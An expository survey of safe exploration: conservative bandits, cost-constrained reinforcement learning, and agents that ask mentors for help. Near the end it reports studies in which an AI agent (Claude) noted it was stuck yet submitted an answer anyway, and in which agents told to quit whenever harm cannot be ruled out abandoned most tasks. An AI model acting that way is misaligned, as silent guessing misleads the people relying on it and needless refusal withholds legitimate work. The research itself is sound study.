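Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, imagine a company called Zonlex that earns money from clicks on its website. The manager wants a learning algorithm to look for better content, but can't afford to lose more than 10 percent of revenue at any time. Researchers call a repeated choice among a few actions a bandit problem, after the slot machine. Wu and colleagues add a floor to it. In every round $t$, the total reward so far must be at least a fixed share of what a trusted default action, the baseline, would have earned:

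$$\sum_{s=1}^{t} \mu_s \ge (1-\alpha)\, t\, \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_s$ is the average reward of the action taken in round $s$, $\mu_0$ is the average reward of the baseline, and $\alpha$ is the share the agent may lose, which is 0.1 for Zonlex.

Under the Conservative UCB algorithm, an agent first picks the action with the highest optimistic score, as an ordinary exploring agent would. It then adds up the lowest plausible rewards of all its past actions and the proposed one. If this worst-case total is at least the floor, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it takes the baseline action, which adds $\alpha\mu_0$ to its surplus.

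Suppose the baseline earns exactly 1 per round, $\alpha$ is 0.1, and an untried action could turn out to be worth 0. Each baseline round earns 1 while the floor rises by 0.9, so the agent banks 0.1. It can afford its first trial in round 10. If that trial earns nothing, it has to save up again:

| Round | Total if a trial earns 0 | Floor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.8 | Baseline |
| 9 | 8 | 8.1 | Baseline |
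| 10 | 9 | 9.0 | Trial, which earns 0 |
| 11 | 9 | 9.9 | Baseline |
| 20 | 18 | 18.0 | Trial |

With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the first trial would have to wait until round 100. A successful trial lets the agent explore again sooner. With $\alpha$ at 0.1, if the trial in round 10 earned 1.2, the total would be 10.2, and the agent could try another unknown action immediately because the next floor is 9.9. When rewards are noisy, a single good result is weak evidence, so the agent needs several before it can count on the gain.

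### What the floor costs

The simplest way to respect the floor is to play the baseline until the surplus covers every loss that learning might later bring, then explore freely. Wu and colleagues show that this multiplies the worst-case regret by roughly $1/(\alpha\mu_0)$, which is ten in the example. Conservative UCB starts exploring as soon as it can pay for one trial, and its regret over $n$ rounds with $K$ alternatives is at most of the order

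$$\sqrt{nKL} + \frac{KL}{\alpha\mu_0}$$

where $L$ is a factor that grows very slowly with $n$. The first term is the regret of the same method without a floor, and the second is the price of caution. Halving $\alpha$ doubles that price, but it hardly grows with time, so over a long run it becomes negligible per round. Wu and colleagues also prove that any algorithm that keeps to the floor must pay about this much in some environment, apart from the factor $L$.

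The guarantee holds with high probability, but it covers average rewards. An unlucky run of visitors could still push Zonlex's actual revenue below 90 percent, and the manager depends on actual revenue. A second version of the algorithm protects the actual total, even if an adversary chooses the rewards of the alternatives. The formula for the reward it gives up in exchange has the square of $\alpha\mu_0$ in the denominator, and Wu and colleagues don't know whether a better algorithm could avoid the square.

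Some of the lost exploration comes from agents overestimating their losses. When the baseline's reward is uncertain, a cautious agent may compare the lowest plausible reward of the new action with the highest plausible reward of the baseline. If the two actions are identical and their shared reward lies somewhere between 0.5 and 1, then with $\alpha$ at 0.1 this comparison gives $0.5 - 0.9 \times 1 = -0.4$. The agent therefore records a loss for an action that is exactly as good as the baseline. *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (Cheng, 2026) instead bounds the difference between the two actions directly. In simulations of 200 rounds, this cut the share of rounds in which the agent fell back on the baseline from 88.2 to 19.4 percent. Re-evaluating old decisions with new data cut it to 0.5 percent, and the agent still met the reward floor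 in every run.

The benefit depends on the data the agent already has. When that data covered only the baseline, the direct comparison reduced fallbacks from 94.1 to 91.8 percent, and re-evaluation brought them down to 12.1 percent. All these simulations used a simple linear model that the agent knew to be correct.

Falling back on the baseline can also stop the agent from learning. *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) studies systems that show a user two options and observe only which one the user prefers, the kind of feedback that developers use to train language models. Showing the baseline twice is safe, but the user's choice between identical options is random and gives the system no information. The paper's algorithm instead pairs the baseline with an informative alternative. This pair stays within the budget because the budget counts only the better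 of the two options, though the user still has to look at the worse one.

### When a trial changes the future

Conservative UCB assumes that a trial affects only its own round. Suppose instead that the untried action in the example ends all future reward, perhaps because it takes the website down for good. As before, the agent enters round 10 with 9 earned and a floor of 9, so the trial goes ahead. The total then stays at 9, while the floor rises to 9.9 in round 11 and 90 by round 100. The rule allows the trial even though it makes the agent break the rule in every later round.

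The mistake was to assume that the worst trial could lose only one round's points, when it could lose the points from all later rounds. If the budget counted the full loss, it would not allow an agent with a 100-round task to take the risk until round 91, when the agent had earned the 90 points it needs for the whole task. If the task had no end, the budget would never allow the risk.

*Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2020) extends the floor to problems in which actions change the agent's situation. An action that looks safe for one step can lead to a state from which the agent can't stay above the floor. Returning to the baseline policy may not restore the budget either, because a policy that does well in familiar states may do badly in those the agent reached by exploring. The algorithm therefore estimates the lowest plausible reward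 of a whole policy before running it.

Garcelon and colleagues prove that the algorithm's performance stays at or above the floor with high probability, and that its regret over $T$ steps grows with $\sqrt{T}$, as it does without a floor. They tested it on a simulated stockroom with space for six items and random demand. Over the first 15,000 of 70,000 steps, the conservative agent never fell below the floor, while an ordinary learner often did, especially when $\alpha$ was small.

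The proof assumes that the environment is ergodic under every policy, so it doesn't cover the ruined website. Garcelon and colleagues leave open whether this assumption is necessary.

A stricter floor doesn't necessarily help. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) requires the expected reward to stay close to the baseline's in every episode (one run of the task), so the agent can't use reward from earlier episodes to offset a bad trial. But an agent can still meet a floor on expected reward by choosing at random. If it tries the possibly worthless action with a probability of one in ten and otherwise plays the baseline, it earns at least 0.9 on average and passes every time. A ruinous action would also pass if the check counts only the current episode.

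### Caps on expected cost

A floor under the reward can miss harm altogether, since a delivery robot may earn plenty while bumping into people. A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, counts harm separately. (A Markov decision process is the standard model of states, actions and rewards in reinforcement learning.) Each step carries a cost as well as a reward, and the agent has to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected total reward $J_R$ whose expected total cost $J_C$ stays within a budget $d$:

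$$\max_{\pi} J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

This formula restricts the agent's final policy, but the agent may exceed the budget while learning it. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) points out that earlier guarantees for a leading family of algorithms allowed "error cancellations", in which strict compliance in one round makes up for a violation in another. The paper gives the first proof for this family that counts every violation in full. *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs* (Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) goes further with an algorithm that, with high probability, keeps expected cost within the cap in every episode. The algorithm needs a policy known to be safe with some margin, and uses that policy when it has too little data.

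*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) uses such a budget to decide at every step whether an agent may explore. Before an exploratory action, the agent adds the cost it has already incurred to a pessimistic forecast of the cost that will follow if a known safe policy takes over afterwards. If the sum is below $d$, the agent explores; otherwise, the safe policy takes over. A remote-controlled race car used this method to learn to drive around three tyres to a goal. It ended up earning about twice the reward of the original safe policy and stayed within its budget throughout, in each of five training runs. The researchers returned the car to a starting position between attempts, and learning without such resets remains unsolved.

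An agent can stay within a budget for expected damage and still cause much more damage in a single run. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021), going left brings one point of reward and one of damage, and going right brings neither. Under a hard limit of 5 points of damage, the best policy goes left five times and then right. Under a cap of 5 on expected damage, the best policy goes left each time with a probability of 5/6. Its average damage is also 5, but about 16 percent of runs cause 10 points or more.

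Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured this effect in five standard algorithms, using simulated robots that had to navigate around hazards with a cost budget of 25. Average cost in the worst tenth of episodes ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget. All but one of the agents also exceeded the budget on average across all episodes. The exception averaged 19, but its worst episodes averaged 139.

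Stricter constraints didn't solve the problem. Tetteh and Fleming tried four kinds on a navigation task, including the method of *Sauté RL* (2022), which shows the agent how much of its budget is left. As the constraints tightened, the robots' reward fell almost to zero while their worst episodes were still far over budget. In simulated running with a speed limit, by contrast, several methods kept the worst episodes within the budget without losing much reward. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the runners could easily find behaviour that was both safe and productive, while the navigating robots rarely did. If so, whether a tighter budget works depends on the task as much as on the algorithm.

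Other methods cap the probability of a high-cost run instead of the average cost across runs, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does. This is closer to what an owner usually wants, but it still permits disasters at a chosen rate. If that rate is 1 percent per run, a thousand runs may include ten disasters.

### Harms that a budget can price

A budget limits the total harm an agent may cause, which makes sense when the harm is repairable, measurable and additive. Lost clicks meet all three conditions because Zonlex can earn back the money, its accounts show the loss within a day, and two lost clicks are twice as bad as one. Kitamura and colleagues give the example of a drone, which may briefly use a lot of power as long as its total use doesn't drain the battery.

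The ruined website fails the first condition. No surplus can make up for that action, so the action itself must be checked before it runs, such as by an overseer who knows what the command does or by a test that the agent can always get back to where it was. A leaked customer list fails the second condition because it may cause no measurable harm for months. A budget based on observed harm would count the leak as harmless, and the agent could repeat it.

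Switching off backup servers fails the third. With ten backups, losing the first or second does almost no harm, but losing the last can be fatal. The gate therefore has to check how many are left, just as a shield checks the whole state before each action. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (Zuo, Stradi and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar test. It counts an action as safe only if the action's own cost is low enough and every state it might lead to still offers a safe way to continue. A low cost at one step can't offset an excess at another. But the agent has to discover which actions are safe, and it breaks the limit while learning. The paper proves only that the total excess grows more slowly than the number of episodes.

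An overseer can combine the two kinds of gate by restricting the acts whose harm can't be measured against a budget and letting the agent use its budget freely on everything else. Someone still has to know which acts to restrict.

### Who sets the budget

The algorithms take $\alpha$ as given. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) says that a large $\alpha$ means the manager is willing to take risks. The agent can't learn the right value from data, because $\alpha$ expresses how much loss somebody is prepared to accept. Cheng likewise lets an outsider put a starting reserve in the agent's accounts to permit some loss, but the reserve never counts as evidence that an action is safe.

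The person who sets $\alpha$ may not bear the loss. Zonlex's budget counts revenue, so a page that misleads visitors but attracts the usual number of clicks uses none of the budget. Visitors have no say in $\alpha$, and their losses count only if someone includes them in the reward or sets a separate limit on them.

Several agents can each stay within budget and together do something nobody would have approved. Suppose ten agents each run one Zonlex website under the rule in the example. The rule allows all ten to make their first trial in round 10, and if every trial fails, the company earns nothing that round. Its total is still 90 out of a possible 100, so each agent has stayed within its budget, but a company that needs cash every day could be in trouble.

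*Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (Afsharrad, Moradipari and Lall, 2025) studies a network of agents that all take the same action. In each round, the action's expected reward, averaged over the network, must be at least $1-\alpha$ times the baseline's. Because this minimum applies to the average, an action can still give one agent almost no reward if the others do well enough.

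A shared budget also doesn't determine which agent should hold back. In *Who Bears the Burden?*, Cao, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe two delivery robots that meet at a narrow corridor, one carrying an urgent package. The rule against collisions doesn't specify which robot should wait, and if both receive the same penalty, both may stop. Their method learns how much of the shared penalty to apply to each agent to raise the group's total reward. In four simulated tasks with 3 to 400 agents, it raised that total by up to 29 percent compared with equal shares or a separate penalty for each agent. The agents that lose least by yielding tend to carry more of the burden, which is efficient but may seem unfair to their owners.

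Dividing the work can also increase an agent's total budget. The shop in the sales-report example allowed its agent five test runs per task. If the agent split the report into three tasks, or started two helpers with the same budget, it would have fifteen runs. The shop could prevent this by setting one limit for the database instead of one for each task.

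## Agents that ask for help in unfamiliar situations

A budget can limit how often an agent asks for help, but the agent still has to decide when to ask. The obvious rule is to ask in unfamiliar situations and act alone in familiar ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) presents an algorithm based on this rule and shows when it is safe.

### The chance that nothing goes wrong

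In this model, the agent observes a state at every step and either chooses an action itself or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action's payoff is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The agent tries to maximise the product of its payoffs, which is the probability of getting through the whole run without a catastrophe.

A sum would hide the danger. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at each of 1,000 steps collects 999 points out of a possible 1,000, which looks excellent. The product is only 0.37, so a catastrophe is more likely than not. Regret is therefore the gap between two products, one for the mentor's policy $\pi^m$ and one for the agent's actions $a_t$:

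$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, \pi^m(s_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state at step $t$ and $\mu_t$ is the payoff. Most learning theory requires only that the average loss per step shrink towards zero, but Plaut and colleagues require the total gap to shrink towards zero as the planned length of the run, $T$, increases. An agent with a longer planned run therefore has to be stricter from the start.

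The agent never sees its payoffs. In reality, too, nobody observes that an action carried a 1 percent risk of disaster, only whether the disaster happened. All the agent can learn from is the mentor's action when it asks, so it needs some way to apply an answer to states it hasn't asked about. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalisation":

$$\left| \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu_t(s, \pi^m(s')) \right| \le L \, \lVert s - s' \rVert$$

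Suppose the agent is in state $s$ but does what the mentor would do in a different state $s'$. Compared with doing what the mentor would do in $s$, this changes the probability of avoiding catastrophe by at most $L$ times the distance between the two states. For example, a program that reads X-rays may have learned that a radiologist orders no biopsy for a certain 3-millimetre spot. If $L$ is 0.1 per millimetre, making the same decision about a similar 3.1-millimetre spot adds at most 0.01 to the risk. SafeOpt relies on a similar limit but starts from measured scores, whereas this agent has only the mentor's choices.

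### Why asking now and then can fail

Plaut and colleagues first prove a negative result. If an agent's rate of asking falls to zero as runs get longer, then in the worst case its regret approaches 1, meaning that the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided. This holds even if the agent knows $L$ and the whole sequence of states in advance.

The proof constructs an environment in which answers hardly carry over from one place to another. States are random points on a line from 0 to 1, which is divided into many equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other carries a small risk, which is greatest in the middle and falls to zero at the borders. Because both actions are safe at the borders, the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalisation. An agent that asks for help in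 one section therefore learns nothing about any other.

Suppose the agent makes 1,000 queries in a million steps, there are 10,000 sections, and $L$ is 1. The queries cover at most a tenth of the sections. Elsewhere the agent has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time, so it takes about 450,000 wrong actions. Each has an average risk of catastrophe of 1 in 40,000, so the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000.

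The proof sets the number of sections between the number of queries and the number of steps, which is always possible when queries grow more slowly than steps. If there were fewer sections than queries, the agent could ask about every section. With a million sections, one for each step, a wrong action would be so close to safe that even an agent that was always wrong would have about a 78 percent chance of getting through.

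### Staying close to what the mentor has shown

The mentor in this construction follows no pattern. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the mentor's policy belongs to a family simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of states for which the family contains every possible combination of yes and no answers. The family of rules "order a biopsy if the spot is larger than some cutoff" has a VC dimension of 1, because no cutoff selects the smaller of two spots but not the larger. The mentors in the negative result can give a different answer in each of 10,000 sections, independently of the others, so their family has a VC dimension of 10,000, and this number grows with the length of the run.

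The algorithm works as follows:

1. The agent observes the state, and a default learner proposes an action.
2. The agent searches its stored queries for states in which the mentor chose this same action.
3. If none of them lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the current state, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action.
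5. At a small, random share of steps it queries the mentor anyway, so that the learner can improve.

The default learner is a version of Hedge, a standard method. It gives every candidate policy a weight, picks a policy with probability proportional to its weight, and lowers the weights of policies that the mentor's answers contradict.

In step 2, whether the agent asks for help depends on the proposed action as well as the state. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is half a millimetre, and the radiologist has chosen "no biopsy" for a spot of 3 millimetres and "biopsy" for one of 6 millimetres. The next spot is 5.8 millimetres. If the learner proposes a biopsy, the agent goes ahead. If the learner proposes no biopsy, the agent asks, because the nearest case with that answer is 2.8 millimetres away.

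The learner keeps the number of mistakes low, and the distance check limits the harm from each one to $L\varepsilon$. A smaller $\varepsilon$ lowers that limit but requires more queries. In the worst case, halving $\varepsilon$ multiplies the number of queries needed to cover the state space by $2^n$, where $n$ is the state space's dimension.

With a suitable $\varepsilon$, regret is at most on the order of $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the agent makes at most on the order of $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$ queries, ignoring logarithms and factors that don't depend on $T$. As $T$ grows, the risk the agent adds to the mentor's own and the rate at which it asks for help both shrink towards zero.

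Besides a simple family of policies, these bounds require the states to be reasonably spread out, so that no opponent can choose them exactly. Plaut and colleagues can drop this condition if the family meets a stricter one, a finite Littlestone dimension, but even the simple cutoff rules don't meet it. The agent must also know the family in advance. This may be the hardest assumption to meet in practice, since a radiologist's judgement doesn't come with a list of candidate rules.

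The guarantee also depends on how safe the mentor is. If the mentor's policy leads to catastrophe in one run out of five, an agent with no regret can do the same. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to deploy an agent in a high-stakes application without a mentor who is almost always safe.

### Environments with no way back

The 2024 model compares the agent with the mentor on the same sequence of states. If the agent enters a bad region, it is judged only against what the mentor would do there, even if the mentor would never have gone there. The agent's only aim is also to avoid catastrophe, so it has no reward to earn. Plaut, Zhu and Russell left open whether an agent could earn high reward in a single attempt, in an environment with irreversible actions, while asking for help less and less often.

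In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut and colleagues proved that it can. Their proof uses three reductions, each showing that anyone who can solve one problem can also solve a more demanding one.

The first starts with an ordinary learner that is told the right answer after every step. Suppose this learner makes at most five mistakes, however long it runs. If the agent asks for help at random in one step out of ten and trains the learner only on those steps, the learner improves a tenth as fast, so the agent makes up to 50 mistakes on average.

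The second reduction adds the distance check. If the check limits each mistake's chance of causing a catastrophe to 1 in 10,000, the 50 mistakes add at most 0.5 percentage points to the total risk.

The third extends the safety guarantee to reward without changing the algorithm. Since the agent never sees payoffs, its behaviour can't depend on what counts as a catastrophe. The guarantee therefore holds for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalisation, including one that covers ending up in worse states than the mentor would have reached. The agent may lose all its remaining reward through a single mistake of this kind, so the proof multiplies the risk by the length of the run. For example, if a run has 10,000 steps worth at most one point each, a 0.5 percent risk means a regret of at most about 50 points.

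The agent starts with no knowledge, nobody resets it, and it never observes its rewards. It asks for help when it faces the choice between Heaven and Hell, because it has no stored answers yet. Earlier guarantees for such environments assumed a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time could ask about every one. Plaut and colleagues allow infinitely many states, since a real agent rarely sees exactly the same state twice.

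### How many queries this takes

In the later paper, both the number of queries and the regret are at most of the order

$$T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$$

again apart from logarithms and other factors. For one dimension, the exponent is 3/4, and a million steps to the power of 3/4 is about 32,000. For ten dimensions, the exponent is 21/22, which gives about 534,000 queries. (The bound in the 2024 paper gives 100,000 and 720,000.) Setting all constants to 1, the bound works out as follows:

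| Dimensions of the state | Queries in a million steps | Steps before the rate of asking falls to 1 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 | $10^8$ |
| 2 | 100,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 5 | 316,000 | $10^{24}$ |
| 10 | 534,000 | $10^{44}$ |
| 100 | 934,000 | $10^{404}$ |

At one step per second, $10^8$ steps take about three years, and $10^{44}$ steps take far longer than the age of the universe. The full bound also includes the distance between the two most dissimilar states, raised to the power $n$. In ten dimensions, increasing this distance from 1 to 2 can multiply the number of queries by 1,024. The bound is then higher than the number of steps, so it guarantees nothing.

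A small colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 numbers, so an agent that treated each number as a dimension would have to ask almost all the time. An encoding of the image might need far fewer dimensions. The bounds are also upper limits for the worst case. Real states often cluster, so an agent that keeps meeting similar ones will ask less. Plaut and colleagues call the bounds "only barely sublinear" when $n$ is large and say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. They expect that an initial set of recorded examples could reduce the number of queries considerably, because the agent would no longer have to explore the whole state space by asking.

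No mentor can answer half a million queries from every deployed agent, so some agents will have to act without one. Liaw and Plaut (2025) studied such an agent in *Learning When Not to Learn*. It can only follow an existing policy or abstain. Abstaining always earns 0, while following the policy earns at most 1 and can lose any amount. The policy is known to be good in one fully familiar situation, and its reward changes at a limited rate as situations get further from that one.

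Liaw and Plaut prove that an agent that always follows the policy on its first step can have infinite expected regret. Their cautious algorithm tries the policy only within a trusted region around the familiar situation, and stops using it in any part of that region where the evidence shows it is harmful. Its average regret shrinks to zero over time if the situations keep coming from the same source. But no algorithm can guarantee this if all the situations are far from the familiar one, because the agent learns nothing by abstaining and every trial might be ruinous. The algorithm also gets exponentially worse with more dimensions, so doing without a mentor doesn't solve the problem.

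### Who measures the distance

A spot of 3 millimetres and one of 3.1 millimetres look almost identical. If the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 millimetres, local generalisation would fail under a measure of distance based only on size. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good encoding would place the two spots far apart because the difference matters. This is logically sound, but whoever builds the encoding must then know where the dangers lie, which is much of what the agent was supposed to learn from the mentor.

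The agent needs neither the encoding nor the value of $L$, only a program that reports how far the current state is from the nearest stored one. Plaut and colleagues admit that such a program amounts to a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, and that nobody has one.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that small changes can't fix the usual detectors. One kind measures how far an input's features (the numbers a trained neural network computes from it) are from those of the training data, and the other measures how unsure the network is about its answer. Neither measurement establishes whether the input comes from a new source. For example, a network trained to tell cats from dogs may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the aeroplane has the features that the network uses to distinguish dogs from cats.

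In one test, a network trained to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown pictures of dogs. Given one picture of a dog and one from the familiar classes, a standard distance measure rated the dog as less familiar only 53.7 percent of the time, when guessing would give 50 percent. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped.

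Choosing features to suit the new images raised the distance measure's score by more than 10 percentage points on average across four networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. But the features that worked for one set of new images made detection worse for others, so the designer would have to know beforehand what kind of unfamiliar input to expect.

### Unfamiliar is not the same as dangerous

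*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested several triggers for asking for help in the video game *CoinRun*. During training the coin was always at the far right of the level, so the agent learned to run right instead of looking for the coin. In the test the coin was somewhere else, and the agent jumped over it. The researchers let the agent ask for help from a second program that had trained on the new levels, and measured how often the agent got the coin for a given share of steps spent asking.

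Asking always helped. But when the agent asked because it was uncertain about its next move, it mostly did so at the right-hand wall, after it had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin, which was the unfamiliar part. Asking at random steps worked better than asking based on any of the five uncertainty measures, and about as well as asking when a detector flagged an unusual image.

To see what was possible, Trinh and colleagues also trained two triggers on the test levels themselves. The one that used the raw image requested help in 11.4 percent of steps when the coin was in view and never when it wasn't. The one that used only the agent's internal features requested help more often when the coin was absent, usually near ledges. Those features probably didn't represent the coin at all, because training had never required the agent to detect it. They therefore wouldn't have shown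 that the situation was unfamiliar.

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) repeated the comparison on a larger scale, testing 23 methods in 19 simulated environments, including mazes, video games and robot-arm tasks. The agents never worked with the expert during training. To set the triggers, the researchers ran practice trials on familiar tasks, using a half-trained copy as the agent and the fully trained agent as the expert.

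No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking at random with a well-chosen probability was again among the strongest methods. In 10 environments, a trigger that had been trained with the real expert on the test tasks did much better than any usable method. Danesh and colleagues conclude that most methods fail because they only compare a single score with a threshold, and that useful triggers will have to be more complex.

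The success of random asking is weak evidence that it can prevent catastrophes. In *CoinRun*, an early hint at almost any point can steer the agent towards the coin. But if a run contains one fatal step, an agent that asks for help at a random 30 percent of steps has a 70 percent chance of taking that step without help.

Agents also often ask for help when they are in no danger. A robot that enters a room with new wallpaper is in an unfamiliar but safe situation, so asking for help wastes the mentor's time. In the theory, the local generalisation assumption ties danger to distance, but these experiments show that this connection can be weak when a trained network computes the distance.

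### When language models ask

Conversations and command lines have no obvious measure of distance, so most work on language models uses the model's confidence or its own judgement as the trigger. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the best rule for a simple case. If asking costs $c_\ell$ and a wrong action costs $c_w$, the agent should ask whenever its probability of being right is below

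$$\tau^* = 1 - \frac{c_\ell}{c_w}$$

If a mistake is four times as bad as a query, the agent should ask when it is less than 75 percent sure. If a mistake is a thousand times as bad, the threshold is 99.9 percent, and even a tiny error in the agent's confidence can lead to the wrong decision. This threshold rule also assumes that the expert overseeing the agent is always right. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), an agent should ask only if its expected loss is greater than the expert's expected loss plus the loss from asking, so it shouldn't ask an expert who knows no more than it does, however unsure it is.

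DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predictions such as whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking or a lender would approve a loan. They told the models how accurate a simple statistical rule was in each case, then observed whether the models acted or asked for help. GPT-5-mini asked half the time when the stated accuracy was about 53 percent, while the smaller GPT-5-nano did so at 91 percent. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted this threshold. When no accuracy was stated, in 66 percent of 304 combinations of model and condition, the models acted as if they were more accurate than they were.

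Training can fix a model's decision rule more easily than its confidence estimates. The researchers trained a small model to calculate the expected costs before deciding. When they gave it an accuracy figure, it made almost no errors, even on a type of task it had not trained on. Without the figure, it invented one and decided correctly only about 84 percent of the time.

In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested agents on longer tasks. They took 300 programming and database problems and removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each, such as how long a "quick" pit stop lasts. The agent could ask questions, and a language model playing the human answered those about a missing fact.

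Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database problems in at least one of three attempts when it was given all the facts, and 39.3 percent when it had to ask for them. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86 to 5.3 percent. On the programming problems, no model solved much more than a tenth. These success rates understate the models' judgement, because one missed fact is enough to fail a task. Claude found 61 percent of the missing facts in the database problems, and an agent that finds each of four facts with that probability finds all four only 14 percent of the time. But GPT-5.3-Codex found only 14 percent of the missing facts, so it seldom asked the right questions.

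Claude often failed for a different reason. In 45 percent of the cases where it didn't do what the task required, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A better detector of uncertainty wouldn't have helped in those cases, because Claude had already detected the uncertainty.

The agents also needed to explore before they could ask. When Claude could read the task but not look at the database, it found only 11 percent of the missing facts, down from 61 percent. An approval requirement that stops an agent from exploring may therefore keep it from discovering what it should ask about.

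Trinh and colleagues then trained an open model with 32 billion parameters, giving it 0.3 points for each relevant question and taking away 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. It asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database problems alone also improved its questions about programming, and vice versa, so part of the skill seems to be general. But a missing definition of "quick" leads only to a wrong answer, and the benchmark doesn't measure whether an agent asks before doing something dangerous.

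Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) came closer to that question in *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*. They tested 12 models on 144 risky tasks with simulated tools, including bank accounts, medical records and door locks. The instructions left out something important. For example, a user might ask the agent to let "Alice Smith" in when more than one person may have that name. The agents could end the task and explain their concerns, which serves as both a fallback and a request for help.

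Mentioning this option raised the average safety score by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 3. Ordering the agents to quit whenever they couldn't rule out harm, or lacked the information to act safely, raised it by 0.40. The average helpfulness score fell by only 0.03. Under that order, Claude 4 Sonnet improved most, from 1.0 to 2.2, and quit 72 percent of the tasks, while Llama 3.1 8B never quit.

If an agent gives up on most tasks and stays about as helpful as before, it must have been handling those tasks badly. All 144 scenarios contained a trap, so the study provides little evidence about how often the order to quit whenever harm can't be ruled out would make an agent abandon harmless work. Taken literally, that order applies to almost any command.

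An agent that starts out too confident may never discover its mistake. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) analyses a system that learns whether its answers are correct only when it passes a question to an expert. After a few lucky results with one kind of question, it may stop passing such questions on, and then it no longer gets the feedback that would correct it. The paper's algorithm avoids this by starting from the most pessimistic estimate of its own accuracy and raising it only as evidence comes in. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) found a related weakness in simulations of a small model that hands difficult tasks to a stronger one. The method fails when the small model misjudges its chances of success. The random queries in the algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell also offer some protection, because the agent makes them no matter how confident it is.

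## Agents that leave first attempts to a trusted mentor

An agent can avoid measuring the distance between situations by following a stricter rule and never doing anything for the first time. A mentor makes the first attempt, and the agent may repeat it afterwards. The people who watched the Atari agents had to recognise a catastrophe before it happened, but a mentor who acts in the agent's place only has to act safely, which can be much easier. Cohen and Hutter (2020) point out in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* that a person may never carry out a certain dangerous sequence of actions because it is so complicated, and still fail to recognise the danger when a machine begins it.

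### A mentor who avoids traps

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, derived a regret bound for an agent that can delegate to a mentor, without assuming that the agent can recover from its mistakes. In each round, the agent either acts or lets the mentor act and observes the mentor's action. The mentor has to be "sane", meaning that it never takes an action that destroys value in the long run, and that in every state it has at least a small probability of taking the best long-term action.

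The agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the world responds to actions and how the mentor behaves. From time to time it picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks whether any remaining hypothesis implies that the mentor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the mentor. It drops any hypothesis whose probability falls below a threshold, because otherwise even a very unlikely hypothesis could keep it delegating forever.

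Suppose the agent in the sales-report example has two hypotheses about "resync". In one, the command refreshes the sales table, and the administrator runs it one time in five when the table is out of date. In the other, it restores an old backup, and the administrator never runs it. The agent considers both equally likely, so it delegates whenever it would like to use the command. If the administrator runs "resync" once, the agent can rule out the backup hypothesis and use the command from then on. Each time the administrator does something else, the odds of the harmless hypothesis shrink by a fifth. After 21 such rounds its probability is below 1 percent, so an agent with a 1 percent threshold drops it and avoids the command from then on, even though nobody has run it.

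Each delegation removes some of the agent's uncertainty in this way, and that uncertainty is limited because the list of hypotheses is finite, so the agent eventually stops delegating. The discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead the agent plans, and $h = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is roughly the number of steps that matter to it. Kosoy proves that, for large $h$, the number of delegations is of the order $h^{1/4}$ with high probability, and that regret, the reward lost, is at most of the order $h^{3/4}$. If a million steps matter, that is about 32 delegations and 32,000 points of lost reward, ignoring constant factors. Those factors can be large, because both bounds grow with the number of hypotheses to the power of 1.5, so a list that is a hundred times longer multiplies them by at least a thousand.

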